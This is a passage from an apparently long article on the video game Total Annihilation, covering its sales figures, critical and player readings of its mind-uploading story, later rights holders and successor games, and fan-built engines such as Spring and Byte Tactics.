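| More than 1.5 million | To about March 2002 | Infogrames, the rights owner | Copies sold worldwide, with no breakdown |

The first figure comes from a Cavedog press release of 30 October 1997, quoted by MobyGames. Cavedog had launched the game in 14 countries at once and boasted of "blasting more than 250,000 games into retail stores". Many of those copies were presumably still unsold. In the United States, the game reached fifteenth place on PC Data's chart in October, at an average price of $48, and had left the top twenty by November. At that price, American customers spent about four million dollars on it by the end of the year. Shops and distributors kept part of the money, but the game had cost only a little over a million dollars to make.

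Taylor gave his figure to PC Gamer about twenty years later. It is right only if more than 400,000 copies sold outside the United States or in the first weeks of 1998. That is possible, but he may be remembering shipments rather than sales. Cavedog refused to give the journalist Geoff Keighley exact numbers, but insiders told him that sales were well over half a million, though this estimate may cover a longer period.

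The earliest source for the sales figure of 1.5 million is an Infogrames announcement, preserved on SPOnG's *Real-Time Strategy Gamers to be Totally Annihilated*. The page is undated, but Rainier (2002), in *Day Of The Sequels*, reported the same news on 19 March 2002. Infogrames was licensing the game to Phantagram, a Korean studio, for a sequel, and gave the sales figure in the announcement's last sentence. As owner of the rights, Infogrames was well placed to know the total, but it was also advertising the series. It is unclear from the announcement whether the total includes expansions, cheap reissues or copies bundled with other products. Sales of at least half a million seem likely, and 1.5 million is possible.

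### What people made of the story

A 1997 Cavedog advertisement in Computer Gaming World described the Core and the Arm as continuing a thousand-year battle over "long forgotten ideals". Most reviewers paid little attention to those ideals, and the reviews in GameSpot and Next Generation don't discuss the story at all.

GamesFirst's critic thought the compulsory transfer of minds was "not a bad premise" for such a game but "largely undeveloped", with no drama or coherent plot to connect the missions. A player on MobyGames complained in 2000 that nothing in the game made him care which side won.

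Later writers were kinder, but mostly because they expected less of the story. *Video Game History* calls the premise "thin for supporting a story, but wonderful for supporting a setting", since a galactic war gives the designers an excuse for lava worlds, metal planets and enormous armies. Any galactic war would have given them the same excuse. *Total Annihilation totally annihilates boredom* (2012), a review in the student newspaper Felix, calls the opening narration unforgettable, but quotes only its last two sentences, about a fight to the death, and leaves out the transfer of minds.

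The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes the idea more seriously. It connects the plot to uploading, a theme the game shares with other science fiction, and calls the setting "appropriately nihilistic". In 2013 a member of Orion's Arm, an online project set in a far future full of machine minds, recommended the game to the others because it resembled their own setting. The replies discussed graphics, armoured solar panels and a forthcoming successor, but not whether to leave one's body.

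Several writers get the two sides wrong. *Video Game History* describes the Core as a group of supercomputer AIs, and VGChartz describes "AI controlled machines" fighting human rebels. Wayward Strategy's article goes further, saying that humanity is "entirely extinct" and that self-replicating machines are fighting each other. A reader corrected the article in the comments, but then gave a history similar to the elaborate one on TV Tropes.

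These mistakes are easy to make because the player sees robots fighting robots. They also leave out the plot's unusual question of whether a patterned person is still a person.

### Players on which side is right

In *Lore Question*, a Steam discussion from 2020 and 2021, players argued over who the villains were. One always considered the Core evil because it had ordered the destruction of everyone who refused patterning. He played as the Arm 99 percent of the time, and when he played as the Core, he allied with the Arm against another Core army. Another player corrected his account of the Core's order.

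The players then debated who had drained the water from a planet. One suspected the Arm, since machines don't need to drink, and another replied that the Core might have wanted coolant for its computers. A player called Frank Exchange Of Views checked the mission texts and found that the Core had drained an underground lake on one world and the Arm had emptied the seas of another for its pilots.

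The same player made the best case against treating the Arm as heroes. He argued that in the last mission the Arm sets out to exterminate every sentient machine on Core Prime, for fear that one surviving mind could rebuild the Core. Peregrine, who favoured the Arm, answered that this fear was understandable after four thousand years of war, and that the Arm spent the peace restoring ruined worlds. The fear also proves correct in *The Core Contingency*, where one surviving Commander nearly destroys the galaxy. But the Arm could have switched the machines off and kept the recorded minds, which would have disarmed its enemies without killing them for good.

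Frank Exchange Of Views found more details suggesting that the Arm, which went to war to keep the human body, had become less strict about what counted as one. In one mission text, pilots normally have their sense of pain turned off, and in another, the pilot of the Arm's Spider has a brain modified with spider genes.

He had liked the Core since childhood because he found a galaxy of machine minds more interesting than yet another galaxy of humans. That is a good reason to prefer a setting, though not much of a reason to impose it on the people who live there. The players said much more about massacres and missing water than about whether patterning preserves the person who undergoes it.

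### Successors and owners

Taylor left Cavedog in 1998, soon after finishing *The Core Contingency*, and founded Gas Powered Games. Cavedog released the fantasy game *Total Annihilation: Kingdoms* in 1999. Infogrames bought GT Interactive that November, and Cavedog closed soon afterwards. GameSpot's *Total Annihilation 2 confirmed* gave a release date of late 2004 for Phantagram's sequel, which never came out.

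Infogrames later took the name Atari and went bankrupt. In July 2013 Wargaming, the company behind *World of Tanks*, bought the rights to *Total Annihilation* in the bankruptcy proceedings. It had also acquired Gas Powered Games, so Taylor again worked for the owner of his old game. When an interviewer asked about a sequel, Taylor answered "you can use your imagination", which PC Gamer took as a strong hint. Wargaming released the original on Steam in December 2015, but no sequel has followed.

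By then Taylor had already made a successor under another name. In PC Gamer's *The making of Supreme Commander*, he says he made a role-playing game first because he didn't want any legal "fog" hanging over the new company. *Supreme Commander* followed in 2007 and also scored 86 on Metacritic. It kept the irreplaceable Commander, the steady flow of two resources and the long war, but not the transfer of minds. All three sides are human. One of them, the Cybran Nation, is made up of people with computer implants and is ruled by a brain in a jar. The brain has given up its body but nobody has copied it, so it falls somewhere between the Core and the Arm.

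*Supreme Commander* kept more of the theme of compulsion than of mind uploading. Its Earth government controls many people with implants against their will, and the Cybrans fight to free them. The game also makes clear that the machines are robots, apart from the Commanders and their deputies, so capturing a tank doesn't mean enslaving its driver.

Jon Mavor, who wrote the graphics engine for *Total Annihilation*, later founded Uber Entertainment and made *Planetary Annihilation*, which raised $2.2 million on Kickstarter, according to PC Gamer. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Planetary Annihilation Seeking Lore Help From Community* describes the game's Commanders as machines that wake after a long dormancy to find their creators gone, remember only scraps of the past, and convert other Commanders to their way of thinking. Uber asked its backers to help write the rest of the story. The minds in this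 game are in machines from the beginning, so none has to be transferred from a body. Wayward Strategy's account of self-replicating machines fighting on after humanity would fit *Planetary Annihilation* fairly well.

### Fan-made engines

Taylor designed *Total Annihilation* to search the player's hard drive for extra files and load them, an idea he brought from *HardBall II*. This made it easy to add new machines. Fans produced thousands of units and maps, and GamesTM counted more than seventy large modifications. One group of modders, the Swedish Yankspankers, eventually built Spring, an open-source engine that runs games based on *Total Annihilation* in full 3D. Two other projects, TA3D and Robot War Engine, set out to run the original game's data on new code.

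Fans were still working on the game in 2026. Nanolathe, a new engine written in the programming language Go, loads the original units and maps on Windows, Mac and Linux, improves the graphics and adds a survival mode. Its programmers have to reproduce the old game's behaviour in new code, so the results can differ slightly from the original.

Byte Tactics avoids this problem by reconstructing readable, editable source code from Cavedog's finished program. The project compiles this code with Visual C++ 5.0, the compiler Cavedog used, and compares the result with the original. If every byte matches, the reconstructed code must behave exactly as the game did in 1997, bugs included. Modders can then change one rule and leave the rest alone. For example, they could let a Core factory pass a dead veteran's experience on to the next machine it builds, as the story suggests it should.
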